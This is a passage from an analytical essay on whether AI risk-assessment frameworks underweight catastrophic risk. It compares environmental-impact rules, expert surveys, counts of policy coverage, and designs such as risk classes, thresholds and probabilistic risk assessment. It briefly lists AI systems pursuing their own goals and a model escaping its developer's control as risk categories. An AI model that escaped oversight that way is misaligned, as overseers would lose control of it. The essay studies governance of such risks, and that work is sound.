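The new rule no longer required a worst-case analysis but, unlike the old one, it explicitly mentioned unlikely catastrophes. An agency that could not get the information now had to say so, explain why the information mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence, including responsible opposing views, and evaluate the possible harm with generally accepted methods. The evaluation had to include catastrophic effects even if their probability was low, provided that the analysis had credible scientific support, was not "pure conjecture" and stayed within the bounds of common sense.

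Agencies no longer had to indicate the probability, though CEQ encouraged them to include reliable figures. They also no longer had to weigh the need for the project against the risk during the review. CEQ thought this weighing belonged at the end, when an official makes the decision.

Lawyers disagreed about what the change meant. Weiss's *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements* described the new rule as a probability threshold. CEQ said that scientific credibility was a standard for the evidence and that missing information still triggered the rule. On CEQ's reading, an agency could not ignore a disaster merely because it was improbable.

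Suppose a US agency wanted to fund the protein-design model and had to write an impact statement. If laboratory tests showed that the model gave useful advice on pathogens, the 1986 rule would have given the agency good reason to evaluate a possible pandemic, even without an estimate of its probability. If nobody had run any tests, the agency could more easily have dismissed the pandemic as conjecture. The 1978 rule would have been stricter in that case, because missing information triggered its worst-case analysis.

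Some courts kept ordering worst-case analyses after 1986. *Worst Case Analysis* (O'Meara, 1989) reports that a federal appeals court in the western states held that the requirement came from earlier court decisions, so CEQ could not remove it by changing its rule. The Supreme Court rejected this view later in 1989.

Under either version of the rule, an agency could accurately describe a possible catastrophe and still approve the project. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* notes that the Supreme Court has said the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". *NEPA Without CEQ* (2026) reports that nobody has ever successfully used the law to challenge the substance of an agency's decision.

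The 1986 rule ended for reasons unrelated to catastrophes. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 order that had told the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) to issue binding regulations. CEQ concluded that it might have no authority to keep the regulations, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) removed them all, effective 11 April. CEQ confirmed the removal in a final rule in January 2026.

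Agencies now rely on their own procedures. The law still refers to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but the government-wide rule that this phrase includes unlikely catastrophes no longer applies. An agency could choose to keep the old definition, but one that does not will be harder to challenge, because the Supreme Court told judges in May 2025 to give agencies' reasonable conclusions "substantial deference".

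### Format, client and political cost

The Office of Technology Assessment examined catastrophes far more thoroughly than a checklist would have, but it also had specialists, contractors and many months. Nobody knows what its staff would have written with the official's form and two days, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the format rather than the extra time and money.

The environmental rules offer a cleaner comparison because the law, the agencies and the type of document stayed the same from 1978 to 1986. In that period, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) rewrote one instruction, which changed what agencies had to say about a disaster they couldn't measure. Like the Leopold matrix, this change suggests that precise wording about unlikely harms matters more than whether the document is a list.

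Who does the assessing also seems to matter. The Pentagon produced the low casualty estimates for a limited nuclear war, and the missile defence project's analysts had not seriously studied how dangerous it might be if both superpowers had similar defences in space. In both cases, an outside office working for a different client found the problem. Federal agencies writing impact statements were assessing projects they wanted to carry out. An AI company that applies NIST's framework to its own model is in the same position.

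An outside client is useful only while it wants to hear about catastrophes, and that can change quickly. Congress closed the Office by defunding it, and the environmental rule disappeared after a president revoked an order that was nearly fifty years old. Removing a warning from voluntary guidance is even easier. NIST needed no vote in Congress or presidential order to leave its early passage on aggregate catastrophic risk out of the main chapters of its framework.

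## Whether catastrophic AI risk is in fact underweighted

A framework can include little about catastrophe and still weight it about right if catastrophe is unlikely enough or other rules already deal with it. Testing whether catastrophic risk is underweighted requires an estimate of how serious each AI risk is and a count of how much attention each gets. Research teams led from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland have produced both, using the same 24 categories of risk.

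### What 272 experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds and members see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The study ran three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions on AI risk and governance. The researchers invited 826 people from their own database or on a participant's recommendation, and 163 of them completed the survey. Other experts came through professional networks or nominated themselves on a public form.

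The 24 risks range from toxic content and loss of privacy to AI-assisted weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their own areas of expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity to show how bad they expected the harm to be over the next five years. The scale covers ten kinds of harm, including these two:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
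|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new AI safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

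Under business as usual, the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were for dangerous capabilities (21.5%), meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident, and for the deliberate use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With pragmatic mitigations, both estimates fell to 12%. The estimates for environmental harm (12%), inequality and unemployment (11%) and concentration of power (11%) also stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

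If these figures are even roughly right, an AI catastrophe is too likely to be called a "tail risk", since a 21.5% chance over five years is nearly 5% a year. That estimate covers all AI systems together, so the health ministry official could still be right that her one protein-design model is unlikely to cause a pandemic.

### Reasons to doubt the percentages

The figures from Saeri and colleagues' survey are probably too high. They acknowledge that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than their peers, and that specialists may worry especially about their own subject. They also chose participants for their knowledge of AI risk, not their forecasting record. Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, although those tournaments counted only catastrophes that killed at least about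 800 million people, rather than one million.

The form of the question may also have raised the estimates. Spreading the points evenly over the five levels would put 20% on catastrophe, and people's probability judgments tend to drift towards equal shares. If an expert gave the equal share a quarter of the weight, a risk with no real chance of catastrophe would still come out at 5%. This might help explain why even toxic content never fell below 5%.

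The top level also includes very different disasters. Both a million deaths and a $100 billion loss count as catastrophic, but at the $8 million per life used by US regulators, the deaths are a loss 80 times as large. Saeri and colleagues accept that their thresholds may not match across kinds of harm, and that experts may have had different kinds in mind. The scale also has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", into which a $50 billion loss would fall, because the researchers raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, when they realised that some risks already cost more than that every year.

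The study's main ranking uses mean severity, an average of harm levels numbered from 1 to 5. On this measure, dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems) tie for first place at 3.49. Concentration of power follows at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. But the average hides the extremes, because an expert who is certain of "substantial" harm and one who sees even odds of negligible and catastrophic harm both give a mean of 3. The chance of catastrophe separates the risks better, and by that measure competitive dynamics is about five percentage points behind dangerous capabilities.

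The order of the risks is more credible than the percentages. In a separate question, every expert saw the full list and chose up to three risks that worried them most, which avoids the problem of specialists rating only their own subject. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and concentration of power came second, at 23.5%. Still, nearly three quarters of the panel did not choose the top risk. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity, so the two rankings don't fully agree.

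### What governance documents cover

The 24 categories come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and lists. The average framework covers only 8 of the 24 categories, and the broadest covers 20, so it is normal for a framework to omit some categories.

Slattery and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the frameworks include risks in the domain of AI system safety. That domain covers systems that are merely unreliable or hard to explain as well as catastrophic risks, so a framework can be counted without addressing catastrophe.

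A study of US federal policy gives counts for each category. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, examined 684 laws, bills, executive orders and other documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI policy at Georgetown University. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified how fully each one covers each risk. "Good" coverage means explicit measures or procedures, usually in a paragraph or more. Hung and colleagues compared these counts with how vulnerable different industries are, but one can also set them beside the Delphi panel's five most severe risks:

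| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 112 or 160 (16% or 23%) | 48 or 62 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 251 (37%) | 41 |
| False information | 12.8% | 91 (13%) | 25 |

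Weapons and cyberattacks have two possible counts because Hung and colleagues' appendix swaps the descriptions of that category and of fraud.

These documents don't show a general neglect of catastrophe. The security of AI systems is the most common topic, mentioned in 332 documents, and privacy appears in 184, which fits the complaint that familiar problems crowd out catastrophes. But unfair discrimination, which is just as familiar, appears in only 87, fewer than dangerous capabilities or weapons on either count. About 40% of the documents that mention weapons also cover them well, compared with 22% for system security.

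The clearest gap is in coverage of catastrophes that would build up slowly. Only one of the 684 documents covers concentration of power well. Seven cover inequality and unemployment well, and two cover environmental harm well, although the Delphi panel thought both risks could still be catastrophic after pragmatic mitigations. AI systems that pursue their own goals also get little attention, with 38 mentions and 10 cases of good coverage. The panel estimated about a 17% chance that such systems would cause a catastrophe under business as usual.

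According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, concentration of power and environmental harm are again among the five least-covered risks in a larger set of about 1,000 documents, most of them also from the US federal government.

### Why mentions are a poor measure of weight

A count of how many documents mention a risk gives one sentence in a failed bill the same weight as a binding law devoted entirely to that risk. Hung and colleagues include proposals as well as enacted rules, and give a narrow document the same weight as a major executive order. NIST's instruction to stop development where catastrophic risks are present would add only one to such a count, but a company that followed it would do more about catastrophic risk than one that only read fifty documents on the subject.

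Different risks also need different numbers of rules. Privacy problems arise in hospitals, schools, banks and police stations, and each may need its own guidance. If only a few companies can build a model that helps design a pathogen, one good law might be enough. A risk could then have a low count because one rule covers it well, or a high count because years of attempts to pass such a rule failed.

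The archive also leaves out most general laws that affect AI without naming it. For example, the United States made it a crime in 1990 to develop biological weapons, and that law applies to someone who uses a chatbot to do so. For this reason, Hung and colleagues warn that thin coverage doesn't prove a risk is poorly governed.

The counts also depend on how the repository divides risks into categories. It has separate categories for unfair discrimination and for systems that work worse for some groups, but only one for malware, autonomous weapons and engineered pathogens. Merging the first two categories or splitting the third would change the counts even if the laws stayed the same.

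Finally, the classifications contain errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its language model tends to find coverage in documents that merely use the language of governance. In an earlier version of the Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the model misinterpreted the category "governance failure" so badly that the researchers could not use that result.

Scores that account for enforcement are more informative than counts of mentions. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* rates 21 governance instruments on 29 kinds of risk, from 0 if an instrument doesn't address a risk to 3 if it has both provisions and a way to enforce them. The average is 0.64. These are one person's ratings, but an average that low suggests that AI governance gives most risks little practical weight, catastrophic or not. To argue that catastrophic risks in particular are underweighted, a critic would have to show that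 they get even less weight than the others.

### The case for preparing broadly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for spreading attention across many harms in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity did, but over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, especially where mistakes are dangerous. This would leave time to notice and correct problems.

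Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit damage whatever its source. In their phishing example, whether a persuasive email is marketing or fraud depends on how it is used after a model writes it, so the model has no way to distinguish the two. Filters and well-trained staff can catch the fraud whichever model wrote the email. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

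A broad assessment framework suits this approach well. An official who works through questions about essential services, security and the people a system affects examines the places where such defences would go, without having to predict which disaster will happen. If a government prepares only for an engineered pathogen and the first serious AI accident shuts down a payment system, its preparations will be of little use.

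Narayanan and Kapoor also think that overweighting catastrophe can do harm. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies might keep terrorists from getting them, but it would concentrate power in those companies and make society depend on a few systems that could all fail in the same way. If they are right, giving more weight to one catastrophic risk can make another more likely.

The argument from slow adoption is stronger for accidents than for misuse. A hospital may take ten years to let a model choose treatments, but someone who wants to kill people with a model's help doesn't have to wait for an institution to approve it. Resilience against a pathogen is still valuable, since vaccines and disease surveillance work no matter who designed it. But resilience measures limit damage only if enough of society survives to carry them out, so they are a weak answer to extinction. Narayanan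 and Kapoor would reply that the probability of extinction is too speculative to base policy on.

### Catastrophe from many smaller harms

Other writers take catastrophe seriously and still have reason to favour a broad list. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes irreversible collapse.

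Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a less dramatic route to catastrophe in *Gradual Disempowerment*. In Saeri and colleagues' summary of the argument, states, companies and cultures need people to work, think and cooperate, which gives people power. Workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and citizens can vote a government out. If AI can replace people in all these roles, those checks may weaken without anyone attacking them, building a weapon or losing control of a particular machine.

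Accident research supports the general idea that small failures can combine. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly connected systems are prone to accidents in which minor faults interact unexpectedly. Chin also points to second-order effects. If AI causes mass unemployment, for example, the worst consequence may be the political breakdown that follows.

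A simple calculation shows how much such combinations could matter. Suppose a society collapses only if its courts, press, elections, banks and power grid all fail in the same year, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing. The yearly chance of collapse is 0.1<sup>5</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. If AI raises each chance to 30%, collapse becomes 243 times as likely, at about 1 in 400. No single change would look catastrophic, because each of the five becomes only three times as likely to fail.

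A short list of disasters, covering pathogens, cyberattacks and rogue AI, could miss most of this. A broad list would probably include a question about each of the five institutions. On this view, the official's questions about jobs and elections are partly about catastrophe, and a critic who counts only the items about mass death will underestimate the list's weight on catastrophe.

### Why a broad list may still miss it

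A checklist can include the right questions and still miss the danger in this example, which comes from the risks in combination. An official who answers five questions separately will record five moderate increases in risk. If each score rises from 1 to 2, the total doubles while the chance of collapse rises 243-fold. NIST's definition of residual risk as a sum has the same weakness. The International Science Council's table has no column for how one answer affects another. Even with 1,725 risks to work from, Slattery and colleagues could not capture interactions between them.

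Most assessments also cover one system at a time. A booking system that replaces two clerks has no noticeable effect on the power of workers, and the official would be right to record none. A hundred thousand such systems might have a large effect, but no single assessment would show it. A broad list is therefore more likely to catch an accumulative catastrophe when a government uses it to draw up a national strategy than when a hospital uses it to buy software.

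Other proposed catastrophes don't accumulate. In Chin's account, a biological attack with AI follows a fairly direct path: a model has the necessary knowledge, someone misuses it, and a pathogen gets out. Questions about jobs, elections and electricity would give no warning of this. Chin also treats sudden and gradual loss of control over AI as separate risks with different causes.

The accumulative view is a good reason not to replace a broad list with a short list of disasters, but it doesn't justify leaving disasters off the broad list. The Council could add one question on mass death to its 74 criteria and keep its questions about courts and elections.

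### Leaving catastrophe to specialised rules

Defenders of broad frameworks can also argue that specialists should assess catastrophic risks. Specialised rules for advanced models exist, and the people who apply them know far more about pathogens than a ministry official does. Similarly, a checklist for buying office furniture doesn't include a question about earthquakes, because building codes cover those.

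The Delphi panel mostly agreed that the companies that build general-purpose models, along with governments, regulators and standards bodies, are highly or primarily responsible for addressing nearly every risk. It usually rated affected members of the public as minimally to moderately responsible, because they have little power to change a model.

The defence works well for a hospital that buys a booking system built on a large company's model. The hospital can't test the model for dangerous biological knowledge, and the model would still exist if the hospital refused to buy the software. If the law requires the developer to run those tests and an independent body checks them, the hospital's own checklist can reasonably concentrate on patient data and missed appointments.

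It works less well where the specialised rules are voluntary. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* finds that companies' own policies have the strongest coverage of risks from the most advanced models. A hospital in a country with no binding rules would be relying on those policies, which a company can change by itself.

The protein-design model is a harder case. It may be too specialised to count as a general-purpose model, so rules written for chatbots might not apply to it, even though it could do much more harm than most chatbots. If the health ministry paid for its development, the ministry also shares responsibility for preventing that harm. Chin notes that risk management is less mature downstream of the leading developers, which is where many such models would be. The official could assume that the developer had checked for pathogens, while the developer assumed that the ministry had.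 Saeri and colleagues similarly warn that when many parties share responsibility, it can end up belonging to none of them.

Specialised rules can also have gaps. According to Chin, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models names four systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Concentration of power isn't among them, and of the Delphi panel's top five risks, it also has the thinnest coverage in US federal documents. Each side of the supposed division of labour could be leaving catastrophes like this one to the other.

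The defence that a broad framework can leave catastrophic risk to specialised rules depends on the framework's purpose and users. It is strongest for the OECD, which set out to describe AI systems and left risk assessment to later work. It is weaker for NIST, whose framework is also meant for the companies that develop the most advanced models. It is weakest for the International Science Council, which suggests that governments use its questions to draw up national AI strategies. These governments can't rely on specialised rules because they are still deciding whether to have any.

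## Assessment designs that keep severe outcomes visible

The University of Rochester Medical Center's *Digital Ethics Preliminary Screening Checklist* (2025) has 27 questions for teams that want to use AI in the center's clinics, teaching or research. Ten have an asterisk, which marks a critical safeguard. One of the ten is whether the team has a plan to assess the system's safety where people will use it. A team that answers "no" should pause at once and consult the ethics service, however good its other 26 answers are.

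A question like this is a gate, meaning that its answer can stop a project or trigger stricter treatment regardless of the other answers. If the same checklist were scored by adding up equally weighted answers, the safety question would count for less than 4% of the total.

Gates need careful wording. Another starred question is whether the AI uses race, gender or other sensitive attributes to make predictions. Taken literally, the rule requires a team that answers "no" to pause, though "no" looks like the reassuring answer. URMC also recommends a pause after more than two answers of "no" or "unclear" in any section. A tool that orders printer paper would get three "no" answers in the safety section just because it gives no medical advice, diagnoses no stigmatised condition and doesn't target vulnerable people. But a team that answers "unclear" on whether it has a safety plan can carry on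 if the rest of the section looks fine. URMC means the list to start conversations, and a sensible team would probably spot these problems, but software that applied the rules automatically would miss them.

None of the 27 questions is about mass casualties, which is reasonable for a hospital. But other assessors have used similar rules for much larger harms. Four such designs can be compared by applying them to the health ministry's protein-design model. Suppose the ministry's experts agree that an attack using the model could kill a million people, but their estimates of the yearly chance range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000.

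| Design | Inputs | Rule | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Answers on eight criteria, including irreversibility | Find the class that matches the pattern of answers | A management strategy |
| Thresholds | Test results or estimates of harm | Compare them with a limit set beforehand | Ordinary treatment, extra safeguards or a stop |
| Quantified scenarios | Chains of events, each with a probability and a death toll | Combine the probabilities and compare them with a limit | A yearly chance for each level of severity |
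| Supplements | An existing framework and a list of catastrophic factors | Check the factors before each major decision | A documented decision to go ahead or stop |

### Germany's six classes of risk

The German Advisory Council on Global Change, known as WBGU, advises the federal government on worldwide environmental problems. The approach in WBGU's *World in Transition*, its 1998 report, is to classify a risk first and then choose the tools for managing it. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, who did most of the work on the classes, describe eight criteria:

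- how much damage the event could do
- how probable it is
- how uncertain the estimates are
- how widely the damage could spread
- how long it would last
- whether anyone could reverse it
- how long it would take to appear
- how much fear and social conflict the risk would cause

The assessor then works through a short decision tree:

1. Does anyone know enough to identify the possible damage and roughly estimate its probability? If not, the activity should go ahead only cautiously and within limits, while researchers find out more.
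2. Is it an everyday risk? If so, multiplying probability by damage works well, and existing laws are usually enough.
3. If it isn't, which of six classes does it belong to?

According to the Council's summary, published by Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung, 2000), one extreme answer is usually enough to take a risk out of the everyday area. Irreversibility alone can be enough, however good the answers on the other criteria, provided there are grounds to suspect that the activity would cause the damage. If a risk also brings little benefit, or if probability times damage is extreme, the response can be an immediate ban or moratorium. The Council's examples of such risks include nuclear winter.

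Klinke and Renn recommend a neutral attitude to potential catastrophe for everyday risks, but consider aversion "absolutely appropriate" once a risk reaches the limits of what people know.

They named the six classes after figures in Greek mythology:

| Class | Probability | Damage | Example | First priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damocles | Low | High | Nuclear power plants | Reduce the possible damage |
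| Cyclops | Uncertain | High | Earthquakes | Find out the probability |
| Pythia | Uncertain | Uncertain | Some genetic engineering | Take precautions |
| Pandora | Uncertain | Uncertain, but lasting | Long-lived pollutants | Develop substitutes |
| Cassandra | High | High, after a long delay | Climate change | Strengthen long-term responsibility |
| Medusa | Low | Low, but widely feared | Electromagnetic fields | Build public confidence |

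The protein-design model seems to belong to Klinke and Renn's Cyclops class, named after the one-eyed giant because only one side of the risk can be seen. The experts know roughly how bad an attack would be but not how likely it is. Klinke and Renn put nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in the same class. They recommend research and monitoring to estimate the probability, then licensing, strict liability and compulsory insurance to prevent surprises, and emergency plans in case these measures fail. They treat an unknown probability as a reason to fund research, whereas in a risk matrix it can lower a hazard's ranking.

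If the experts couldn't estimate the death toll either, the model would belong to the Pythia class instead, and the ministry would start with precautions, such as limiting where people may use it. A plan to publish the weights would bring the model closer to the Pandora's box class, since copies could spread everywhere and nobody could recall them.

The weak point is the choice of class. An official who thinks the public exaggerates the dangers of AI could classify the model as a Medusa, and the ministry would then run an information campaign instead of a licensing scheme. Klinke and Renn say classification is almost automatic when experts agree on the data. When experts disagree, Klinke and Renn recommend structured expert surveys, followed by discussion with politicians and the public. With AI, experts disagree about probability, which is what separates a Cyclops from a Medusa or a Damocles.

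A good classification doesn't guarantee action either. The German government welcomed the Council's analysis, but promised only to examine each recommendation and take up the suitable ones.

### Thresholds in laws and company policies

A threshold is a limit that someone sets before seeing the result of an assessment. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recount that 16 AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to define the point at which severe risks become intolerable unless adequately reduced. 27 countries and the EU also said there that they would define thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris, but the closing statement of that summit, in February 2025, contained no thresholds.

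The simplest threshold is the amount of computation used to train a model. Developers can measure it early, but it is a poor guide to what a specialised model can do. SB 53, California's September 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. ESM3, a large protein model from 2024, took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or 1% of that threshold, so the ministry's model could easily fall outside the law. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had a separate threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which would have covered a model on ESM3's scale. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

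SB 53 also has a severity threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't distinguish between an attack that kills 51 people and one that kills a million, since both exceed the threshold. It also doesn't give a probability at which a risk becomes "material". Large developers have to publish how they set thresholds and assess these risks, but the law doesn't require them to stop at any particular threshold.

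The final version of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires companies that sign it to go ahead with a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable. Each company sorts each risk into tiers, mostly by what the model can do, then decides for itself which tiers are acceptable and allows a safety margin. The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

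Companies' own frameworks also rely mainly on capabilities. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model is "Critical" if, roughly, it could help an expert create a dangerous new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too.

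For the protein-design model, a capability threshold avoids the dispute over whether the risk is 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. The developer has to find out how much the model would help a terrorist, which is difficult but possible, and doesn't have to predict whether one will try to use it. A limit on risk would be harder to apply. If the ministry refused any model with a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, the experts' estimates would fall on both sides of the limit and wouldn't settle whether to refuse this one. Raman and colleagues expect this problem with rare events in general, because estimates tend to span a broad range.

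Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk. Two models with equal test results can differ greatly in danger if one has published weights and the other runs behind careful screening. Capability thresholds are also coarse, so a model just below the line may get ordinary treatment even though it's almost as dangerous as one just above it.

Raman and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs extra safeguards before release if it lets novices complete half the steps towards a pathogen. If a determined attacker might do 15 percentage points better than the volunteers in a test, the developer should add the safeguards when the volunteers can complete 35% of the steps. The 15-point margin is a guess, but outsiders can see it and dispute it.

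Another criticism is that these thresholds neglect slow harms. Raman and colleagues object that companies concentrate on misuse of advanced capabilities and leave out effects such as large-scale discrimination or the decay of democratic norms. Their own first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious use, and they widened it after discussions with outside experts. SB 53 counts only single incidents, so its definition excludes harms that build up gradually.

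### Curves and event chains from nuclear safety

Safety engineers also use frequency-severity curves to keep large accidents apart from small ones. The curve shows, for each number of deaths *N*, how often accidents kill at least *N* people. To draw it, an engineer lists the possible accidents, estimates the yearly chance and death toll of each, and keeps a running total of the chances, starting with the deadliest accident.

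Suppose the ministry has three scenarios for the protein-design model, and uses the middle of the experts' range for the attack:

| Scenario | Deaths | Yearly chance | Yearly chance of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack with a pathogen | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Faulty medicine | 100 | 0.1% | 0.11% |
| Laboratory accident | 1 | 1% | 1.11% |

The attack has its own point on the curve, far from the others, and that point stays in the same place however many laboratory accidents there are. The scale has no top category that would group a million deaths with a hundred. The table also shows that the attack accounts for nearly all of the expected harm, 100 of about 100.1 expected deaths a year.

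Regulators compare such curves with a limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its yearly chance is above 1 in 5,000. The Netherlands long used a stricter guideline for hazardous sites, under which the yearly chance of *N* or more deaths should stay below

10<sup>−3</sup> / *N*<sup>2</sup>

An accident with ten times the deaths therefore had to be a hundred times as rare, which makes the Dutch rule catastrophe averse.

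Neither limit was meant for a million deaths, but both can be extrapolated that far. If the British figure falls in proportion to the death toll, the limit for a million deaths is 1 in 100 million a year. The Dutch formula gives 1 in a quadrillion. Even the experts' lowest estimate for the model, 1 in 100,000, is a thousand times higher than the British limit, so the risk would exceed both limits whichever expert's estimate was used.

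This limit may be too strict. Nobody could demonstrate that a powerful model has less than a 1 in 100 million chance of enabling such an attack, so the ministry would have to refuse almost every model with any plausible route to one. It could choose a more lenient limit, but it would then be deciding how large a chance of a million deaths the public should bear, and no engineering calculation can settle that.

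Drawing the curve also requires probabilities for accidents that have never happened. Engineers estimate these with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they break an accident into a chain of events and estimate the probability of each one. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core.

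*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook for applying probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors start from features of the system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and trace how they could lead to harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. For each risk, they record their evidence and assumptions, then place its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. The workbook combines the results into a report card.

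With made-up numbers, a chain for the protein-design model might look like this:

1. Someone tries to use the model to make a pathogen this year: 20%.
2. That person gets a dangerous design past the safeguards: 10%.
3. They manage to produce and release the pathogen: 5%.
4. It spreads and kills a million people: 10%.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 1 in 10,000. The chain is more useful than the total because it shows where the ministry could act. If better screening cut the second step from 10% to 1%, the whole risk would fall to 1 in 100,000. The chain also shows which estimate to revise after a capability jump. If a new version can guide someone through laboratory work, the official knows that her 5% is out of date.

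The obvious criticism is that the numbers are invented. If all four estimates were too low by a factor of three, the true chance would be about 1 in 120, and if all four were too high by the same factor, it would be about 1 in 810,000. Four modest errors can therefore produce a wider range than the one the experts began with. Broad bands make this uncertainty easier to see but don't reduce it. The estimates may also depend on one another, since someone able to defeat the safeguards is probably also more skilled than average in a laboratory.

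The method is also harder to apply to AI because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, the way an engineer can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an advanced system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs, and concede that no current method gives complete guarantees.

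Still, an assessor can update a chain as evidence arrives. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks to support thresholds for cyberattacks. These networks link uncertain causes and effects, so evidence about one changes the estimates for the others. In the pathogen example, if testers got past the safeguards in half their attempts, the estimate for the second step would rise from 10% to 50% and the total to 1 in 2,000. A ministry with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would then have a reason to act and could say which finding had changed its assessment.

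### Berkeley's additions to the NIST framework

An organisation that already uses a broad framework may not want to replace it. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have written supplements for users of NIST's framework, and they began while NIST was still drafting it.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, took an existing NIST severity scale and added factors that could lead to catastrophe for society. These include badly specified goals, many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the intended one, and the potential for failures that hit several essential services together. Barrett and colleagues also tell assessors not to ignore a scenario just because they can't yet measure its probability or consequences, and to decide in advance which events should trigger a new assessment, such as the unexpectedly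 early arrival of much more powerful AI.

Under this guidance, the health ministry official could not have dropped her pathogen question for lack of data, and the model's potential for misuse would have pointed her to the "high" severity level.

However, "high" covers both the loss of individual lives and catastrophe for a whole society, and only several severe or catastrophic effects together count as "very high". One patient's death and a million deaths could therefore get the same rating. The added factors bring the pathogen to the assessor's attention but don't distinguish it from an ordinary fatal accident. Barrett and colleagues allow numerical estimates instead of the scale, which would fix this if the assessor used them.

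In a later supplement for developers of general-purpose models, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) select nine high-priority steps as a minimum, so a busy team doesn't have to give equal priority to all 72 of NIST's subcategories. The nine include setting limits for unacceptable risk, looking for factors that could lead to catastrophe and tracking important risks that nobody can measure yet. They recommend that developers check or update all nine before deciding whether to proceed with a major stage of development or investment.

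Teams that follow the 2025 profile will also see NIST's instruction to stop, because it appears in the guidance on setting a company's risk tolerance.

Under the profile, organisations should also divide the work so that whoever has much better information or ability than others for a task takes responsibility for it. The developer of the protein-design model would therefore run the tests for dangerous biological knowledge, and the ministry could ask to see the results instead of assuming that someone had done the tests. Barrett and colleagues also recommend the OECD's framework for describing a model's beneficial uses, but they want developers to consider every foreseeable kind of use and misuse.

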